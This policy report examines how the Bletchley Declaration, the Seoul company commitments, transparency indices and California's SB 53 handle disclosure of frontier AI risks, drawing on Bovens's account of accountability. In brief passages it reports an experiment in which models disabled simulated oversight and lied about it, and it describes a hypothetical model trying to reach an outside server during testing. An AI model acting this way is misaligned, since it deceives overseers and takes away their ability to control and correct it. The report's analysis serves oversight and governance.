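# Transparency and accountability in national plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harms from frontier AI

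## What the Bletchley Declaration asked for, and the terms needed to judge it

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, and of the European Union agreed on a joint statement about the risks of the most capable AI models. The UK Government published the statement as a policy paper, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

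The Declaration deals with disclosure in one sentence, in which the signatories "encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability". This applies to the actors' plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" potentially harmful capabilities and their effects, above all to prevent misuse and "issues of control". Developers, American states, the European Union and several national governments have since set up ways of reporting on such plans, and these differ considerably in what they disclose and to whom.

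### How the sentence reads

The Declaration's signatories only "encourage" disclosure, a weaker verb than the "resolve" they use for their own commitments to cooperate, support a scientific network on frontier AI safety and keep up a global dialogue. The Declaration contains no deadline, named recipient or penalty for disclosure, so a company or government that disclosed nothing would not break any rule.

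It is unclear whether the relevant actors include governments as well as developers. The preceding sentence says that developers of unusually powerful systems bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, so the natural reading is that the request is addressed to developers. Journalists immediately read it that way. BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley declaration* (2023), for example, describes the addressees as the actors developing frontier AI technology. But the previous paragraph gives all actors a role in AI safety and lists nations first, and later, where the signatories want more openness from companies alone, they write "private actors". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) counts both the technology companies and the governments of the countries that house them among the responsible actors.

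The wider reading mattered in practice from the start, because a government that tests models has its own plans and findings to disclose or withhold. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute at the summit, a state body for building public-sector expertise. According to another UK Government policy paper from the summit, governments also planned to share the outcomes of safety evaluations with other countries where a model would be deployed.

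Nowhere do the signatories define "context-appropriate". The nearest thing to a gloss is a condition in that second paper, under which governments would share test outcomes where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", and this leaves the last word as open as before. A developer could take the phrase as permission to publish very little. It also supports a stricter reading, on which a disclosure is appropriate only if it gives the recipient enough to act on: a regulator deciding whether to intervene needs more than a customer choosing a product. (The companies that made commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, filled part of the gap with an explicit exception for publication that would raise the risk.)

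Context-appropriate transparency here means deciding how much detail to disclose based on who will receive it, how risky releasing it would be and what the recipient can do with it. Full disclosure means publishing everything known about a risk, the tests for it and the safeguards against it to everyone at once. Secrecy means that nobody outside the organisation learns any of this.

### Frontier models, misuse and loss of control

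The signatories define frontier AI by comparison with the best models of the day, and later definitions do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that grew out of the Bletchley summit, describes frontier AI as "particularly capable AI that matches or exceeds the capabilities of today's most advanced AI". A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that meets this description. OpenAI's GPT-5 met it when it was released in August 2025, but any model stops meeting it once others are clearly more capable. Legislators need a more definite criterion, so several laws use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

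Bengio and colleagues call misuse "malicious use" and define it as "using something, such as an AI system, to intentionally cause harm". Cyberattacks are a well-documented example. General-purpose AI systems can find software vulnerabilities and write malicious code, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use them in their operations.

The terms diverge more on loss of control. The Declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means the match between what a system does and what people want from it. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control much more narrowly, as a scenario in which general-purpose systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". They judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Their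 definition would exclude most of the events that developers have had to report, including the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. This report therefore uses the term more broadly, to mean that a model acts outside what its developer or user authorised, in ways they cannot readily correct.

Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment that shows the behaviour on a small scale. Researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". The models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. This behaviour can overlap with misuse, since a person could also deliberately direct a system to undermine human control.

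### What there is to report

Measuring, monitoring and mitigating all leave records, and these records are what a developer or a government can disclose or withhold.

Developers measure a model through evaluations, which range from standard question sets to red teaming, where testers act as attackers. The results show, for example, whether the model can write code that exploits a software flaw or help someone troubleshoot the production of a biological weapon. A score means little without knowing how the test was run. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published the week before the summit, lists details that should accompany a result, including the time and resources spent, the testers' expertise, independence and level of access to the model, and the limitations they expected. These details have become more important since then because, as Bengio and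 colleagues found, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed.

Monitoring produces incident reports and records of how people use a model. The UK Government envisaged incident reports that would describe the event, where and when it happened, the parties affected and the harm they suffered, the models involved, the people responsible for the response, and how the organisation could have avoided the incident. The reports would also cover near-misses.

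Mitigation produces descriptions of safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers, limits on who may use it, and security around its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). The most informative addition to such a description is a comparison of the model's capabilities before and after the developer applies the safeguards. Publishing details of safeguards is awkward, however, because a precise account of a filter helps people get round it.

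Taken literally, the Declaration covers only plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harms. A developer could publish an excellent testing plan, keep every result private and still comply. That would fit poorly with the stated aim of preventing misuse and issues of control, because outsiders cannot tell from a plan whether it is working.

### Transparency is not yet accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) distinguishes transparency from accountability, which the signatories pair as if one brought the other with it. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but his account applies to companies with little change. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a single journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum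 can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

In this view, transparency is a precondition for accountability, because a forum with no information cannot ask much. But Bovens does not count openness alone as accountability, because releasing information publicly does not put an organisation under the scrutiny of anyone in particular.

Scholars disagree about the last element, the consequences. Some hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens thinks there must at least be a possibility of sanctions, whether or not the forum ever uses them. Without that possibility, he argues, there is only "non-committal provision of information". He defines sanctions broadly, to include fines, a veto over the actor's decision, pressure on a minister to resign, and career damage from bad publicity.

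If bad press counts as a consequence, an AI company that publishes its test results and then has to answer reporters' questions is already accountable to some degree. But it falls short on another of Bovens's conditions, that the actor must feel obliged to come forward and must not be free to give whatever account it likes. Bovens treats public reporting as only a first step towards what he calls social accountability, because the possibility of judgement and sanction is often absent and "the public" is seldom a definite body with which an actor could debate.

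The safety policies that AI companies published just before the summit are an example of transparency without accountability. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that the companies released them on 27 October 2023, after the Technology Secretary requested them the month before. The request covered nine areas of safety, including reporting and information sharing. Anyone could read the policies, but the request gave nobody the power to demand details the companies had left out. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the policies of six leading companies a good step, but his group's analysis found key detail missing, and he wanted academia, civil society and government to provide external oversight.

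Accountability can exist without transparency. In a civil service, a minister can question and discipline an official without the public hearing of it. A developer would be accountable in the same way if it gave a security agency a confidential account of its defences and the agency could question that account and order changes.

The Declaration's wording therefore seems odd. An organisation can "provide" transparency by itself, by publishing, but accountability also requires a forum, and the signatories named none. Their verb fits better with the looser idea of accountability as a virtue, a good quality that an organisation displays, which Bovens distinguishes from the institutional kind in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. A forum in his narrower, institutional sense also judges past conduct, whereas the Declaration concerns plans. A forum could still assess those plans if a developer published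 in advance what it would test and which results would stop a release, and the forum later asked whether the developer had kept to that.

### An early proposal for different recipients

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* contains the most developed account, at the time of the summit, of how disclosure might be fitted to context. One practice the UK Government listed for companies was to "share different information with different parties", and the paper discusses each party in turn.

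| Recipient | What it would receive | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Central government bodies, regulators, security agencies | Complete information, under strong security | Oversight of potentially high-risk development |
| Independent evaluators and auditors | Much of what government receives, case by case | Evaluation and technical audit |
| Other AI companies | Lessons from risk assessments, some details of incidents | Learning and better practice |
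| Users of the model further down the supply chain | Specific information, such as uses that breach the terms of service | Managing risk in their own products |
| The public | Summaries of risk assessments, test results and incidents | Scrutiny and confidence |

In the paper's example, a company may do well to report a summary of how a model performed on tests for dangerous capabilities, but publishing the detailed techniques for drawing out those capabilities could do harm.

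The paper also gives two grounds for redacting a company's public report. The company should remove passages that expose a model's vulnerabilities or help dangerous capabilities to spread, unless publishing them would do enough to reduce the risk. To protect its commercial interests, it should also remove commercially sensitive material, such as detailed information on training data. The paper makes no similar exception for this material, but suggests that governments could share it with industry in aggregated or anonymised form. It also warns against procedures so strict that they produce "excessive opacity", and proposes that an independent panel of experts from several disciplines might oversee decisions about what to share.

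The UK Government wanted companies to inform the authorities before training, during it and before deployment, and to report more serious incidents as soon as possible. It wanted complete information to go to "relevant government authorities", but conceded that governments were still working out which bodies these should be. It added that nobody should read the paper as government policy. In Bovens's terms, it worked out in some detail how an actor might inform a forum, but left judgement and consequences largely to others.

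### Five questions for every case

Bovens sorts accountability arrangements by asking to whom the actor gives an account, who the actor is, what the account is about and why the actor feels compelled to give it. For frontier AI the actor is usually easy to identify, and the British paper shows how much turns on timing and redaction. Five questions therefore apply to each law, company report or incident:

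- **What does the developer or government report?** Plans, test results, records of use, incidents and safeguards are separate things, and a plan alone reveals nothing about how a particular model performed.
- **To whom?** The recipient may be the public, a regulator, a security agency, an outside evaluator or another company. What matters is whether it can act on what it receives.
- **How soon?** A result that reaches a regulator after release comes too late to affect the decision to release.
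- **What does the developer or government withhold, and on what grounds?** Readers can contest a redaction that the publisher marks and explains. They may never notice a silent omission.
- **Who can check it?** Checking takes access to the model or to the underlying records. Holding the developer or government to account also takes the standing to ask questions and the power to attach consequences to the answers.

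## The Seoul commitments: publish unless publication raises the risk

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the opening day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about managing severe risks from their most capable models. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the signatories, along with Zhipu.ai in China, Mistral AI in France, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the companies would "provide transparency and accountability on their plans to develop safe AI", which is very close to the wording of the Bletchley Declaration.

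AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text lists eight numbered commitments. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and say what they would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these points before the following summit, in France in early 2025.

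The companies promised more transparency than the Bletchley signatories had asked for, covering how they carry out these steps as well as their plans. They offered much less on accountability. In commitment VI, they promised to maintain internal governance, with assigned roles and sufficient resources. In Bovens's terms, there is an actor but no forum, because nobody outside the company gains a right to question it. Commitment VIII comes closest to providing a forum, but it only requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in assessing their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company could comply by stating that no outsider is involved.

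### What commitment VII allows a company to withhold

Commitment VII makes publication the default. Companies "will" publicly disclose how they implement the first six commitments, except where doing so would raise the risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They "should still" share the details they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home government or a body it appoints, "as appropriate".

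The grammar leaves it unclear whether the words about societal benefit qualify only the commercial exception or both exceptions. If they qualify only the commercial one, a company may withhold anything that would raise the risk at all, however much the public would gain from knowing it. Almost any result from a test for dangerous capabilities would meet that condition, since an attacker could use even a bare score to choose which model to try. If they qualify both, the company has to weigh the added risk against the benefit of publishing, much as the British paper of October 2023 had proposed for redactions. The second reading fits better with a rule that makes publication the default.

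The promise to inform trusted actors is weaker than the promise to publish because it uses "should" instead of "will", and "as appropriate" gives the company more room not to share. This matters because the exceptions to publication are only defensible if someone does receive the withheld details.

The companies define a home government as the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore inform the United States, and Zhipu.ai would inform China. Any other government, even one whose citizens use the model every day, counts as a "trusted actor" only if the company decides to trust it. Under these commitments, a country without its own frontier developer can rely only on what the companies publish.

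The companies also set no deadline for disclosures after the first framework, and did not promise to say when they had left something out. If a company omits a test result without saying so, readers cannot tell from the published document whether it ran the test.

### The case for partial disclosure

The reasoning behind commitment VII can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some details help attackers more than they help defenders.
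2. Recipients differ in how much harm they could do with such details.
3. A trusted recipient can check the developer's work on behalf of a public that cannot see it.
4. Therefore a developer should publish what is safe to publish and give the rest to recipients who can check it.

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, named the general problem and defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes several types. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea without any details. Drawing attention to something can be hazardous even when it is already public, because it shows people where to look. These distinctions are useful for frontier AI because a test report can contain all three: the test questions,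 the idea behind an attack, and the news that a particular model is good at carrying it out.

#### Do details help attackers more than defenders?

From the 1990s, by contrast, many computer security researchers published the software flaws they found in full, sometimes with working attack code. They argued that criminals might already know about a flaw, that users cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, and that software makers often ignored private reports until publication embarrassed them into a fix. The last argument applies directly to AI companies, because a developer has little commercial reason to hurry to fix a weakness in its safeguards when it knows that nobody else is aware of it.

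Many researchers and software makers now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw first tells the maker privately and publishes later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. The secrecy is temporary, and the maker does not control when it ends.

This works for software because the maker can usually produce a fix. It also works fairly well for a weakness in the safeguards of a model that runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can change a filter for every user at once. It works badly for models whose weights anyone can download, because old copies stay in circulation, and worse still for a laboratory method of producing a pathogen, which may have no fix. Publication therefore raises the risk permanently for a few details and temporarily for many more.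 It does not raise the risk for most of what the companies promised to be open about, such as their thresholds, who decides on a release, and whether they ran the tests they had planned.

#### Do recipients really differ?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into a scheme under which companies would report to government bodies, other developers and independent experts. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive information about how a company trains its models and what it plans to do with them. Risk assessments, incidents, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards would go to all three groups. Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to take part. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would be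 reporting. The scheme does not include reporting to the general public, so it would fulfil only the second half of commitment VII.

The difference between recipients is real but easy to overstate. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that malicious actors could intercept the reports and that the intended recipients could misuse them. A rival developer might try to reproduce a dangerous capability described in a report. A security agency that learns how a model finds software flaws may prefer to exploit the flaws. They propose dividing the information within government, so that a cybersecurity agency and a biosecurity agency each see what concerns them. This limits the damage from any one leak, but it may leave nobody outside the company with all the information.

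Sorting the information is also difficult. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both a safeguard that other developers would be entitled to see and a commercial advantage that its developer could withhold. Kolt and colleagues offer worked lists for cybersecurity and biosecurity rather than a precise dividing line.

#### Can a trusted recipient check on the public's behalf?

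The same paper sets four tests for a government recipient. The recipient must be able to keep the information secure, have the technical competence to understand it, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. Kolt and colleagues describe this combination as a new "muscle" that governments would need to develop. Most objections to the premise amount to the claim that governments have not developed it yet.

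Early experience in Britain supports the objection about authority. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a late April 2024 Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. Without it, the institute could not test their models before release, however skilled its staff were.

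Independence is harder to establish. A company's home government may want it to beat foreign competitors, or may be one of its customers. If such a government received every withheld detail and did nothing, the public would have no way to notice. Financial auditing suggests a partial remedy. Shareholders rely on a signed opinion from someone who has read the company's ledgers, rather than reading the ledgers themselves. A government body or evaluator could likewise publish what it examined and concluded, without the hazardous details, though this only helps if the company cannot edit the opinion.

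#### The developer judges its own exception

Even if all three premises hold, someone must still decide which details are dangerous, and at Seoul the companies kept that decision for themselves. Kolt and colleagues list several reasons a developer might stay quiet that have nothing to do with attackers: protecting intellectual property, avoiding damage to its reputation, limiting legal liability, and fearing that competitors will disclose less. A company with an embarrassing test result can always say that publishing it would help terrorists, and outsiders cannot refute this without seeing the result. Commitment VII includes a balancing test for the commercial exception but not for the safety exception, so a company acting in bad faith would do better to invoke safety.

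There are several possible replies. The British paper of 2023 suggested an independent panel to oversee decisions about sharing, and California later required developers to describe and justify their redactions. Kolt and colleagues favour legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with approved auditors to help detect it. But they warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some companies from testing rigorously, and propose protecting companies from liability that arises from what they report. That protection might well make reports more candid, but it would also remove one of the consequences that Bovens thought accountability needs.

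These objections show that partial disclosure needs its own safeguards, though none of them justifies publishing a pathogen protocol. Someone other than the developer should be able to see what the developer has withheld and overrule its decision. The Seoul commitments don't provide for this.

### Six items and who should receive them

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a new model and has six pieces of information about it. The table shows one way to apply the argument to them.

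| Item | Public | Government body or outside evaluator | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risk threshold | Full text | Full text, with any hazardous reasoning behind it | Full text |
| The score on a biology test | Score, comparison with experts, whether it crossed the threshold | Full results and method | Results, in return for their own |
| The test questions | A description and harmless samples | All of them | A description of the method |
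| A known weakness in a safeguard | Details after a fix, or a summary if no fix exists | Details at once | Details at once if their models share it |
| The number of banned accounts | Totals by type of misuse | Serious cases and supporting records | Patterns of misuse to look out for |
| A near miss in internal testing | A short account after the investigation | A prompt first report, then a full one | The lessons, without the company's name if necessary |

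The threshold is the easiest thing to justify publishing. It gives an attacker almost nothing, and without it nobody can tell whether a test result should have stopped the release. It also has to be precise enough to use. The companies themselves wrote at Seoul that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

Publishing the biology score is more debatable. Kolt and colleagues would send such results to governments, developers and experts, whereas the British paper favoured public summaries. A score creates some risk by drawing attention to the model, but it contains no instructions. Publishing a summary seems right, because without a score, readers can't tell whether the model has reached the threshold.

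*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives companies credit for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce a risk evaluation. This is sensible for a test of bias, but the prompts in a test of weapons-related biology may point towards the difficult steps. Once they are online, they can also end up in the training data of later models, which then do well because they were trained on the answers. An outside evaluator who is given the prompts privately and reruns the test can provide most of the same assurance.

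For the safeguard weakness, timing matters more than who receives the details. The developer has good reason to keep them from the public while it works on a fix, but little reason afterwards. As with software vulnerabilities, someone other than the developer should set the deadline for publication.

Publishing the number of accounts a company has banned does not help attackers, and commitment VII makes no exception for embarrassment. A rise in that number may mean more misuse or better detection, and readers cannot tell which without knowing how the company looks for misuse. But describing those methods in full would help people avoid being caught.

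Near misses are the information a company is most likely to withhold. For example, a model might try to reach an outside server during a test and fail only because an engineer happened to have closed a connection. No victim would come forward, because no one was harmed, but other developers may have left the same connection open. Kolt and colleagues include near misses in their scheme for this kind of reason. They suggest removing the company's name from the version that goes to developers and experts, but not from the government's. The Seoul companies made no specific promise to report incidents. A near miss falls under commitment VII only if it counts as part of how a company implements its risk assessments.

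### What the companies published, and how it scored

More organisations had joined the original 16 by 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Not all signatories have published the framework they promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve companies that had, ten of them from the original group. It names six that had not: Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute from the original group, and 01.AI and Minimax from the later one. IBM and Samsung, which also signed at Seoul, are on neither list.

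The study, by researchers at SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. The researchers developed 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it, 50% if the framework addresses it moderately but leaves important gaps, and 100% if the framework could hardly address it better. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. The researchers gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider".

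The scores were low. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any framework for each criterion would score only 54%. The table also shows the two groups of criteria that most directly concern disclosure.

| Company | Overall score | External transparency | Sharing of test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 72% | 77% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 53% | 64% |
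| G42 | 24% | 72% | 21% |
| Meta | 21% | 33% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 28% | 43% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 58% | 64% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 37% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 37% | 43% |
| Magic | 11% | 20% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 32% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 28% | 43% |

External transparency makes up 5% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total, so it counts for only 1.25% overall. Sharing test results, which is part of the treatment score, counts for another 1.25%. A company could go from saying nothing about its risks to perfect external transparency and gain little more than one percentage point overall. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well a company keeps commitment VII. Transparency also affects every score indirectly, because the researchers assessed only the published frameworks. A company that had excellent practices but did not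 describe them would score the same as a company with none.

Some criteria closely match the Seoul text. One covers sharing information with governments and other companies, the second half of commitment VII. G42 and Anthropic scored 90% on it, but seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so all twelve scored zero on that criterion. This seriously weakens the case for partial disclosure, which depends on a trusted recipient being free to say what it found.

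Thresholds were mostly vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, often because they used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. Some thresholds became vaguer over time. Google DeepMind had set one for a model that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In the next version of its framework, it dropped the figure and compared the acceleration with "historical rates". xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded those for cyber tests in July 2025. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

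At Seoul the companies said they would publicly explain such changes and give their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several changes by xAI and Google DeepMind, and point out that without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is learning or backsliding. Anthropic published a long explanation in February 2026 when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Its score in the table is for the previous version of its policy.

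The exact numbers warrant caution because scoring takes judgement, SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, and the researchers checked whether a process was present, not whether it was good. A framework also can't show whether the company that wrote it follows it. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

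### What companies disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index fills some of this gap by assessing what companies have disclosed in practice about their main models. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers collected the information on the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers replaced many of the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, made several of them stricter. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computation and energy used to train its model in the 2024 edition but not in the 2025 one.

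IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

Most of the 100 indicators have little to do with misuse or loss of control. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour, electricity and water. The most relevant here are five on risks, five on safeguards and seven on monitoring after release. These cover, among other things, whether a company discloses misuse incidents and which outsiders tested the model before release. A separate indicator covers statistics on how often a company enforces its rules on use. A company can therefore score well overall while revealing little about severe risks, or score badly because it discloses nothing about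 its training data. IBM could score 95 and still be absent from both of SaferAI's lists because the index and the Seoul commitments cover different things.

xAI's framework scored 75% for reporting externally on its risks, one of the highest marks on that criterion, but the company shared last place in the index. This suggests that a company's promises to be open are a weak guide to how open it will be.

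Wan and colleagues found that companies often publish test results but say too little about their methods for anyone to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. The percentage of overlap would help readers interpret any test score, and it is hard to see how revealing it would help an attacker. Neither exception in commitment VII seems to cover this omission.

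The index mostly rewards public disclosure, so a company earns little credit for a full confidential report to a government. The public cannot tell from a low score whether a company is reporting diligently to a trusted recipient or not reporting at all.

### The OECD questionnaire and the later summits

A third approach is to ask every company the same questions. In 2023, the G7 agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025, the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire on how organisations apply the code. Topics include how a developer identifies risks, secures its systems and manages incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

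The questionnaire makes it easier than the Seoul frameworks do to see what a company has skipped, because an empty or evasive answer sits beside other companies' answers to the same question. But the code has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to set thresholds and hold back a model that exceeds them, and the questionnaire has no confidential part for details that are too dangerous to publish. The OECD does not audit the answers, so readers still depend on the company's word.

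According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 27 countries and the EU, though not China, also promised at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, and aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. Common thresholds would have made the companies' frameworks much easier to compare, and developers would no longer have decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable.

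The Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce the missing frameworks. Its closing statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign, only noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, and no one was assigned to check whether companies had kept them. When Stelling and colleagues revised their study after the New Delhi summit of February 2026, more than a year after the deadline, they still listed the same six signatories as having no framework.

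## California, New York and Illinois: public summaries and confidential reports required by law

California was the first American state to turn promises like those made at Seoul into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026.

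CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law, SB 53, as a compromise. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to get outside safety audits and be able to shut down their models, and would have made their liability for harm clearer. SB 53 contains none of these provisions. It requires developers to write down how they manage severe risks, publish most of that, report some of the rest to the state, and follow what they wrote. Legislators noted that the major companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks support this.

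### Who has to report, and on which risks

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties concerning risk apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a well-funded laboratory can train a very capable model before it has sold much. Such a laboratory must report serious incidents but need not publish a safety framework or test results.

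The California Legislature limited the law to catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
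- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Cyber misuse mostly falls outside this definition. If a criminal group uses a model to write attack code and directs each step itself, a human is overseeing the conduct, so even a billion-dollar attack might not count. The definition also excludes harm from lawful activity by the federal government and from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

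### What the public receives

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. following national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
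4. reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out;
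10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight.

The list covers more than the Seoul commitments, especially on models that a company uses only internally. But a company only has to describe its approach to each topic. The law does not set a threshold or require a particular test or an outside evaluator. The vague thresholds that Stelling and colleagues criticised could probably satisfy the second item.

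The main advance on the Seoul commitments is that a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. This gives developers an incentive to promise less, because each additional promise is another they could be penalised for breaking.

A developer can also change the promises in its framework, which it must review at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Unexplained changes like those that Stelling and colleagues found would now break the law. But the text does not require advance notice, so a company could relax a threshold, release a model under the relaxed version and explain the change a few weeks later.

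Developers must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than the day they deploy it. A smaller frontier developer's report need only give practical details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that covers these points is enough. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025, before the law took effect, which would probably have violated this rule had it been in force.

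Publication on the day of release is early enough to inform customers, but it gives a regulator no time to object. The law does not treat giving a third party access mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so an outside tester can work on a model before anything about it is public.

### What only the state receives

Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office. Early in 2026, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, noted that the office had not yet released an official reporting system and was offering contact details instead. The office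 now has an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as a confidential route for both the summaries and the incident reports. Members of the public can also use the portal. The office must review incident reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public.

The summaries on internal use cover models that no customer has seen. A developer may use such a model for months to write code or run experiments, and without this rule nobody outside the company would hear of the risks. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing, and the law gives the office no explicit power to refuse it. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so how much the state learns depends on how often and how carefully the company assesses itself.

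Developers must report incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or another public safety agency instead of the Office of Emergency Services. Mondaq points out that the law does not define "discover". Discovery could occur when an automatic alert goes off or when an investigator concludes that the event qualifies. A company with poor monitoring discovers its incidents later and so has more time to report them.

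The initial report is short. The office's form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The British list of 2023 covered considerably more. A Californian developer that learns more after reporting may amend its report but does not have to.

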